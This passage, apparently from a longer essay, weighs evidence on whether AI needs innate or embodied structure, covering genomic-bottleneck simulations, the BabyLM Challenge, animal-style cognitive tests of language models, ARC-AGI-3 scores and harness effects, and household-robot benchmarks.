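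The bottleneck alone does not show that much of behaviour is innate, because a genome that specified only a general way of learning would fit through it even more easily. Zador's evidence for innate behaviour comes from animals. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Innate structure can also guide learning. A rat pup has to learn the places outside its nest, but it does not have to learn how to map them. Its brain begins to form a map the first time it explores there.

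The size of the genome is fairly encouraging for machine intelligence, because less than a gigabyte is tiny beside a large model. But even a small amount of information can take a great deal of computation to find. A safe's combination may be only six digits long, yet someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million. Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> operations is for the computation needed to find the rules, while Zador's gigabyte is a limit on their length. An engineer who could work out the rules by studying brains might avoid most of the search.

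### Simulations of the bottleneck

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether simple wiring rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used one small network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. They gave every neuron in the larger network a label made of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strong the connection between them should be. The procedure then went round in a loop:

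1. The researchers trained the large network for a while on its task.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the connections that had resulted.
3. They used the small network to wire a new large network, which began the next round.

One task was to recognise handwritten digits, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The large network had about 636,000 adjustable numbers, and ordinary training got it to 98% correct. After 500 rounds, a small network with fewer than 2,000 numbers could wire a large one that was 94% correct before any training. When the small network had only 613 numbers, the large one started at 79%. On a harder task with colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, a network wired from 92 times fewer numbers started at 76%, compared with 89% for a fully trained one.

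These networks were skilled from the start, but they learned no faster than a random network. They improved along the same path, starting from a point further on. The rules also did not always help with a new task. Rules from digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, while rules from the colour photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying the whole trained network. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers, which respond to simple image features, the compressed version learned faster than a direct copy. A simulated cheetah that learned to run without a bottleneck often slid on its back or chin. With compressed wiring it ran normally, and it adapted more quickly when the researchers increased gravity.

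Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found a similar saving in a test of memory. Their network received a stream of ones and zeros and had to determine whether the number of ones among the most recent digits was odd or even, for longer and longer stretches. It grew by adding copies of a module that already worked, and a small generator network set the connections between them. When the researchers trained these connections directly, the number of adjustable values grew with every module, but with the generator it stayed nearly constant. In networks with small modules, the generated wiring also held up better when the researchers disturbed it.

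These results are good evidence that a compact description can hold useful innate skills, the part of Zador's argument that most needed support. They do not show that evolution must have provided those skills, because both teams found the rules by training on the task itself, using the same error-correcting method that engineers use for other networks. Shuvaev and colleagues also acknowledge that in their loop each generation passes on what it learned, which genes do not do. No one has yet shown that a bottleneck helps a network learn a wide range of unrelated things, as it would have to if it explained human generality.

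### How much language children and models get

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. A language model may train on ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. If models need all that text to make up for lacking what evolution gave children, they should do much worse when trained on only 100 million words.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests this. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, drawn from sources such as conversations with children, children's stories and film subtitles. One common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one.

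The third round was the first to limit how many times a model could go through its training text, because models that made more passes had done better in 2024. In the larger category, a model could go through 100 million words ten times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the best entries changed the network's design or its training objective. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to complex, but this was less effective. Models trained with feedback from a larger teacher model could become quite good, though models trained only on text generally did better. Training models on pictures as well as text remained difficult. Some of the tests require extra training for each task. The organisers looked into asking the models the questions directly, without examples, but concluded that models trained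 on so little text cannot reliably pick up a task from their input. They cite an earlier study in which the circuits behind this ability appeared only after training on billions of words or word fragments.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the BabyLM winners with models from several related studies. It finds that models trained on a child's amount of data generally fall short of people on grammar, and that training on speech addressed to children helps in some cases but not in others. The winner of the 10-million-word category in the third round had no such speech in its training data. The paper also questions how childlike the training is, since a child hears each sentence once and most of these models go through their text three to ten times.

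For decades the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with constraints on which grammars are possible. BabyLM models learn a good deal of grammar without any built-in rules of language, which weakens the strongest version of his argument. But Bazin and colleagues warn that picking the better of two sentences is easier than judging one by itself, and that the probability a model gives a sentence depends heavily on its meaning. The models also start with structure that people had to find. The winning teams improved them by changing the network before training, much as evolution changes the brain before learning begins. These changes were not specific to language, so a child might likewise need a good starting design but not an innate grammar. According to the organisers' BabyLM page, the fourth round, in 2026, adds Dutch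 and Chinese, which is a useful check because a design that works only for English would be a poor model of a newborn.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a neural network could learn from one child's experience. A boy in Australia had worn a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of his waking life in that time, to train a network to match video frames with transcripts of what people were saying. The network started with no knowledge of language or objects. When asked to pick which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball" or "car", it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A well-known model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored about 67% on the same test. The network's accuracy fell to about 35% on photographs of objects from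 outside the boy's home.

The result shows that a general learning method can begin to learn word meanings from very little data. It does not show that either the boy or the network learned without innate help. The boy chose where to look, and babies are born with a tendency to look at faces and moving things. This probably made his recordings much more useful for learning words than footage from a camera on a shelf. The researchers also gave the network written words, so it did not have to find where one word ends and the next begins in a stream of sound. The network learned mostly the names of things, whereas a two-year-old can also use words to ask for them.

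### Whether pretraining is a kind of evolution

Comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's ten trillion assumes that both are learning. If a model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it predicts text, does the job of evolution, we should compare the child with a model that has already finished it. Zador suggests that supervised learning could just as accurately be called "supervised evolution". In animals, he sees evolution slowly adjusting the starting design over generations and, within each generation, learning quickly adjusting each individual. Ordinary network training does the work of both in a single process.

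Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of what they do. He sees animals and infants as learning mainly by trying things, and thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding intelligence. He rejected the suggestion that pretraining gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience. He argued that without a goal, nothing makes one answer right and another wrong, so what the model has picked up cannot count as knowledge to build on.

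Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in a post and then on the podcast in October. He said that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it could not do if it had to learn from nothing by trial and error. Evolution gives animals much of what they need before they start learning. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining as a substitute, which Karpathy called a "crappy evolution." He also said that engineers are building ghosts rather than animals, because their models start by imitating what people have put on the internet. In his view, pretraining gives a model both useful ways of thinking and many memorized facts, and too many facts may hold it back.

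Karpathy seems right that Sutton's squirrel is not a blank slate. A squirrel that had to learn to jump between trees purely by trial and error would probably die before it succeeded. Sutton's complaint about goals also applies less to present models than to pretraining alone, because later training rewards them for results such as a program that runs. But the genomic bottleneck weakens Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution. Evolution can pass on only a short set of rules, so a zebra can be born knowing how to run but not knowing facts such as the capital of Peru. Pretraining is more like learning in this respect, because it directly adjusts every connection in the network.

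The amount of computing is also a poor match. Training Grok 4 took around 500 times as much computing as a human upbringing and around one 200-trillionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution. One likely reason it took so much less than evolution is that the training text already contains many of the results of evolution and culture. A model may therefore get some of evolution's results without repeating the search, as a student can learn in an afternoon a theorem that took mathematicians a century to prove.

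By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, language models are extremely slow learners if pretraining counts as experience. They may be quite fast if it counts as what they have before learning begins, since a pretrained model can pick up some tasks from a few examples. Neither choice is quite fair, because pretraining includes practice at many of the tasks that people later use as tests. A better comparison would give a child and a pretrained model a task new to both and count how many examples each needed.

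### Erden and Faltings on development

Zador emphasizes what an animal has at birth. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden and Faltings (2025) focus instead on how a body grows, and think engineers have taken their idea of evolution from an incomplete theory. The Modern Synthesis, the standard account for much of the twentieth century, combined natural selection with genetics. It explained how genes become more or less common in a population, but explained little about how they build a body. Erden and Faltings see the same gap in machine learning, where engineers adjust millions of numbers to improve an average score and pay little attention to the structure that results.

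Developmental biology has since filled in much of what was missing. Some genes control when and where other genes are active, so a small change in one of them can redeploy a whole process that already works. Biologists altered one such pathway in fruit flies and got fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. Bodies also adjust as they grow. Much of the tissue in a growing limb forms in response to signals from the developing bone and skin, so a mutation that changes the bone doesn't need a matching mutation for every other part. The growing brain makes far too many connections and then removes the weaker ones.

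Erden and Faltings think these mechanisms could help with a well-known weakness of neural networks. A network that learns a new task often loses an old one, because training can change the connections the old task relies on. Engineers can mix old examples in with the new ones, but a system that kept learning for years would need to store and repeat more and more of them. Erden and Faltings propose that a network should instead grow new parts where it needs them, try out variations there, and leave working parts alone. Higher-level controls could then reuse those parts in new combinations, as control genes do. They don't want engineers to evolve an artificial genome, because they think it would take too many resources.

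The diagnosis fits systems such as GPT-5, which could not store new long-term memories. The proposed solution is much less certain. Erden and Faltings say that early programs of this kind give promising results, but that some have had trouble scaling up. A similarity between two theories doesn't show that a solution for one will work for the other. Engineers might also solve the problem in a way that has little to do with growth, such as giving a model searchable notes.

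### What would show that innate structure is indispensable

Every learner needs some built-in assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, so the dispute is over whether a machine needs anything like the particular structure that evolution gave animals. Zador argues that it does, because human abilities are so specialised that only a machine structured like a brain could match them. In 2019 he said that neural networks could not match a four-year-old at tasks such as language and common sense, and he doubted that bigger networks would be enough. Language models have since become very good at language with a design that owes little to the brain's detailed wiring. This counts against his prediction, although the models needed to train on far more words than a four-year-old hears.

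A better test would be to record everything that several children see, hear and do in their first few years, and train many networks on the recordings. Some networks would start with a plain, general design and others with wiring rules copied from animal brains. Researchers would then give them all new problems that young children can solve. If only the networks with animal-like wiring succeeded, and the plain ones stopped improving however large they were and however many times they went through the recordings, that would be strong evidence that children depend on innate structure. The researchers would have to try many plain designs, because one failure might only mean that they had chosen a bad one.

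To show that machines also depend on innate structure, researchers would have to give the plain networks more data. If a thousand times as much experience closed the gap, innate structure would be a way of saving data, and engineers with that much data could do without it. Zador would have a much stronger case if the gap stayed the same as the data grew, and closed only when the researchers added the animal-like wiring. The simulations by Shuvaev and colleagues don't show this pattern so far. Their compressed networks began with an advantage on the task they had inherited, but the random ones caught up through training.

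## How machines perform on tests made for animals and in unfamiliar settings

Zador doubted that neural networks could match a four-year-old, and other accounts of intelligence also imply that machines will have trouble with certain tasks. If thinking depends on a body, machines without one should have trouble with hidden objects, obstacles and tools. If human generality comes from childhood, machines should have trouble in unfamiliar surroundings where nobody tells them what to do. Researchers have tested animals on both kinds of problem for more than a century. Animals cannot explain what they are thinking, and the researchers have learned how easily a test can mislead.

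### Rules from research on animals

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could calculate, and Hans often gave the right answer to strangers too. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions without knowing the answers. Hans then nearly always got them wrong. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Questioners had been leaning forward slightly to watch his hoof and moving their heads when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw their heads move.

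In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against such mistakes. Morgan's canon says that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Morgan had watched his fox terrier learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog used to push its head between the railings, happened to lift the latch one day, and gradually got quicker at it. A visitor who hadn't seen it learn might have thought that it understood latches.

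The canon is harder to apply than it looks. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then picked the same one from several more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose, not the general idea of matching. Most people would find one rule simpler than 17, so the canon cannot just mean preferring the simplest explanation. Under the canon, we should try explanations based on memory before those based on abstract ideas. This order makes even more sense for a language model, which can memorise far more than a chimpanzee.

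However, learning from many examples can lead to a general rule rather than memorisation. Pigeons trained to match pictures memorised the answers with a set of 24, but switched to the general rule with sets of up to 768. A network trained on varied problems might do the same.

Morgan's canon protects against giving an animal too much credit, but researchers also sometimes give too little. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of dogs and hidden objects. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of things out of sight. Later work showed that the dogs failed because the container distracted them. On other tests,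 they do seem to know where hidden objects are.

Language models can also fail for reasons irrelevant to the ability being tested. A model receives a long number in chunks of a few digits. If the chunks start from the left, the units of one number may not line up with the units of another. Models that seemed unable to add large numbers did much better when researchers grouped the digits from the right.

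Comparing species fairly is also difficult because they have different bodies and senses. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues point out that an elephant can pick up a tool with its trunk, while a fish has to use its mouth. Researchers therefore adapt the equipment to each animal and try to keep the problem the same. This is harder with machines because they don't share the common ancestry that animals have, and many programs can't see or move.

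### A language model and a test for rats

Rane and colleagues turn these lessons into five rules for testing language models. Researchers should look for other explanations of a success, vary the materials, study how a subject fails, distinguish what it does from how it does it, and give it a fair chance. They try the rules out on transitive inference, such as working out that Ann is taller than Carol from knowing that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol. Researchers have reported this ability even in rats and wasps.

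Rane and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in less and less familiar forms:

| What GPT-4o had to put in order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three letters, from two statements | 100% |
| Animals, truthfully described from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Meaningless strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals, with their sizes falsely reversed | 78% |
| Words whose order it had to learn by trial and error | 40% |

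In the last version, seven unrelated words had a hidden order. In each trial, the model saw two words that were next to each other in that order, picked one and was told whether it was right. It soon mastered these pairs. After 60 trials, it had to choose between words it had never seen together, and it did no better than chance.

The drop to 78% is good evidence that the model was partly relying on prior knowledge about animals, much as Hans relied on his questioner. The failure with the hidden order is harder to interpret. Animals usually get many more than 60 trials, and the model may not have treated the words as having an order. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference, but the test may have been unfair in the same way as the one for dogs. The test also covered only one model, which is now more than two years old.

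Rane and colleagues borrow the term "functional" from research on meerkats. Adult meerkats bring their pups prey that they have injured, and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists call this "functional" teaching because it works as teaching whether or not the adults understand what the pups know. A machine can likewise functionally explore or reason. We only need to look at functional abilities to find out whether machines fail where the bodily and developmental accounts imply they must.

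### Hidden food in the Animal-AI environment

In 2019 Shevlin and colleagues described the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that gives programs the kinds of problems used to test animals. A program controls a simple creature in a simulated arena with realistic physics. It sees what the creature would see and can move and turn. It earns a reward for reaching a green ball, which stands for food. The program can first explore a "playground" to learn how things behave, but it never practises the test problems.

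In one type of problem, the green ball rolls behind one of two walls. A program that only heads for anything green fails here because nothing green is in view. To succeed, it has to remember where the ball went. But success would not prove that the program treats the ball as still existing, since it might just walk towards the last place where it saw green.

An experiment with newly hatched chicks suggests a way to rule this out. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara showed chicks an object moving towards two screens and blocked their view before it disappeared. One screen was too small to hide the object, and the chicks tended to search behind the other. They had previously seen the object vanish only behind identical screens, so they had had no chance to learn that size mattered. A program that only follows green would have no basis for choosing between the two screens.

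In a 2022 paper, Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs from the competition. The two groups were about equally good at simple navigation, and both were poor at using tools. The children were much better at going round obstacles and finding hidden objects. The programs had bodies, in the simulated sense that Fellous and colleagues allow, and had learned by moving around and getting rewards. A body of this kind was clearly not enough for them to do as well as the children, although the result may have looked at the time like support for the view that machines need bodies.

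Two years later, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues let language models control the creature with written commands. The models, which included GPT-4o, completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. A later paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rodent Behavioral Neuroscience Paradigms*, reports how freely available models did on text versions of tests made for rats and mice. The best model succeeded 52.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% for random choices and roughly 78.9% for real rodents. The models were especially weak at finding their way and at keeping track of what had happened during a trial.

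These low scores are weak evidence of how the best machines of 2026 would perform, because the top scorer was a small model, far less capable than GPT-6 Astra. One model's success rate also ranged from 20% to 57% depending only on how the researchers presented the problems. That 37-point difference was larger than the gap between the best model and the rodents.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* describes games that test whether a player can figure out how an unfamiliar environment works. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and must discover what the keys do, which shapes matter and how to win. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that children pick up very early, such as that objects persist,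 that things can bounce and that some things pursue goals. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned in the earlier ones.

For every level a machine completes, its score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the number of actions taken by a middling player among the people who completed the level, and $a$ is the number the machine took. Thinking does not count as an action. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. It gets nothing for a level it does not finish. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

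Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started extremely low. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25%, measured against the second-best of ten human players. In April the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published revised scores measured against a middling player. Opus 4.6's revised score was 0.50%, the best of any model at the time of release. By July the record had risen to 7.8% and then 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on another.

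The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games. The private games used for official scores are harder, so the average person might well do worse on those.

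### Why one model has two scores

Astra's two scores are for the same model on the same private games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses OpenAI's own memory system, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

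OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. The harness discarded the reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, leaving the model with a list of its moves and a few short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

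OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect in its own tests of Astra. The model scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness with its reasoning setting turned off, but at most 62.7% on the standard harness with that setting at its maximum.

The right figure depends on what we are comparing. We should compare Astra with Sol on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for putting Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, because the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Astra's 99.9% seems fairer for comparing it with people, since the human testers did not forget their plans after each move. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed on the standard harness too. That would show that it takes good notes, which is a useful skill, but a person who needed notes to remember her last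 thought would have a memory problem and might still be very intelligent.

Some kinds of help are unfair. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained some of its designers' solutions, much as von Osten's movements contained the answers for Hans. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet, who helped create the games, making a similar distinction. He rejects a harness made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. OpenAI's memory system is acceptable because it restores something Astra normally has and adds no information about the games.

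With this memory, Astra took fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to keep finishing the games in fewer actions even after machines learned to finish them. Astra also wrote itself notes in its own shorthand about where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next, and these notes would be hard to explain as lucky guesses.

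However, Astra is efficient only in the number of actions it takes. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. People would presumably also need fewer actions if they could think for as long as they liked between moves.

### How unfamiliar the games were

A test of adapting to new tasks works only if the tasks are new to the model. The older ARC puzzles use numbers to stand for colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, it did not tell the model which number meant which colour, but the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. Gemini 3 had apparently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

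Training on similar games may also explain Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public. The Decoder compares this gain with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game, built from common elements, before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same general type, though he cannot tell what Anthropic used.

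Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it. Chollet raised this problem when he said that a fair measure of intelligence has to control for practice. But most of the human testers had presumably practised too, by playing video games. Training on similar games would weaken the claim that Astra learned from almost nothing, but its success would still have some value, because the private games are deliberately different from the public ones and Astra had to find out the rules of each.

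Machines may also have reasoned better than the low scores in March suggested. A model receives each picture as text, in effect a list of 4,096 colours. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, completed every level of all five. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier, some of the puzzles are essentially spatial, and a model can finish a game without being efficient. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty was in seeing what was on the screen.

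*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also attributes failures more to perception than to planning. Its game-playing agent completed 143 of the 183 public levels, typically using 23% fewer actions than people on those levels. ARC Prize, however, argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that perception could not be the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 nearly mastered one game through the same interface when given the right harness. That result is weak evidence about the other games, since it comes from a single game and people supplied the strategy.

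If perception was the main problem, supporters of embodiment were partly right about these models, because they would expect a system that had never moved through space to have trouble making sense of a spatial scene. But later models largely overcame the problem without a body.

### Robots in the home

Machines do much worse when they have to handle real objects, or even realistic simulated ones. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford, teams programmed a simulated household robot to do 50 everyday jobs, such as picking up rubbish and putting away decorations. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, about 1,200 hours of people controlling the robot. The winning team's robot scored 26%, including credit for partly completed jobs.

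Real robots had also begun to work in unfamiliar homes by then. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, although it still made mistakes. Robotics is advancing fast enough that these results are best treated as a minimum for what robots can do now. But clearing the plates from any kitchen table as reliably as Astra completes a level would be a very large improvement on 26%.

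This fits Brooks and Moravec's expectation that sensing and moving are hard to build, but it does not show why. The 1,200 hours of demonstrations amount to about 100 days of a toddler's waking life, while language models train on more text than anyone could read. Robots may be clumsy mainly because nobody has recorded enough of what hands do. If so, they should improve steadily with more data, without needing any property unique to living things. If a thousand times as much data made little difference, the bodily account would look much stronger.

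### Which predictions have held up

The clearest failed prediction is Brooks's, that engineers would have to master sensing and movement before reasoning. Machines instead became very good at abstract problems while robots still struggled with washing dishes. The two kinds of ability can evidently develop separately, at least in machines trained on what people have written.

The developmental account has also lost some ground. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues see large models as a way of passing on what people already know, and the teapot experiment seemed to show that models were weak at discovering things for themselves. But no one had written down the rules of the private games for Astra to pass on. It found them by trying things and seeing what happened, a simple form of discovery. Training on similar games might explain its speed, but not how it knew what a particular key did in a game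 it had never seen.

These games do not test Gopnik's main claim about exploration, which concerns what children do before anyone has set a goal. In the official test, the model's instructions begin by stating that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to work out what winning involves, but reaching each new level is a sign that it is on the right track. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. This is one reason it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

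Some predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. Fellous and colleagues suggest that general intelligence needs a body but allow the body to be simulated. It is unclear whether Astra has a body in their sense when it moves a figure around a grid. If it does, the requirement is so easy to meet that it excludes very little, and if it does not, Astra's success is evidence against their view. Jaeger and colleagues hold that no program can fully work out what is relevant in an open world. A score of 99.9% on closed games does not refute this, and they have not named a task that would.

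Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, come closer to a testable claim. They define intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means, and they think living things are especially good at this because their parts constantly adjust to one another. One of their examples is a tadpole that can learn using eyes transplanted to its tail, even though the eyes connect to the spinal cord and not directly to the brain. Engineers could run a similar test on a robot by moving its camera from its head to its hip and counting how many attempts it needs before it can pick up a cup again. If robots with nothing like a living body adapted as well as animals do, that would count against Pezzulo and Levin's explanation.

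### A test that could decide more

Supporters and critics could learn more from a test whose results they had both predicted in advance. Researchers would secretly build a simulated room with unfamiliar physical laws, such as objects of the same colour sticking together or heavy things rolling uphill. The players would include five-year-olds, adults and AI systems with their normal memory, all controlling the same simulated body. Each would spend an hour in the room with no goal, no score and no hint that a test was coming. The researchers would then set twenty problems that anyone who had discovered how the room worked could solve.

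Copies of the AI systems would skip the free hour and watch recordings of the children playing instead. If a system did badly after its own free hour but well after watching the children, its weakness would be in exploring, as Gopnik's account suggests. If it did badly both times, it might be unable to make sense of the room. The researchers could then give it a written list of where everything was at each moment. If the list did not help, but systems trained by controlling robots solved the problems easily, the bodily account would have its best evidence yet. If the ordinary systems did as well as the children after their own free hour, both accounts would have failed in the setting where their supporters have most reason to be confident.

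The test would have to suit all the players. The children would need controls that small hands can manage, and the machines would need pictures in a form they can read. Otherwise the researchers might repeat the mistake others made with the dogs.
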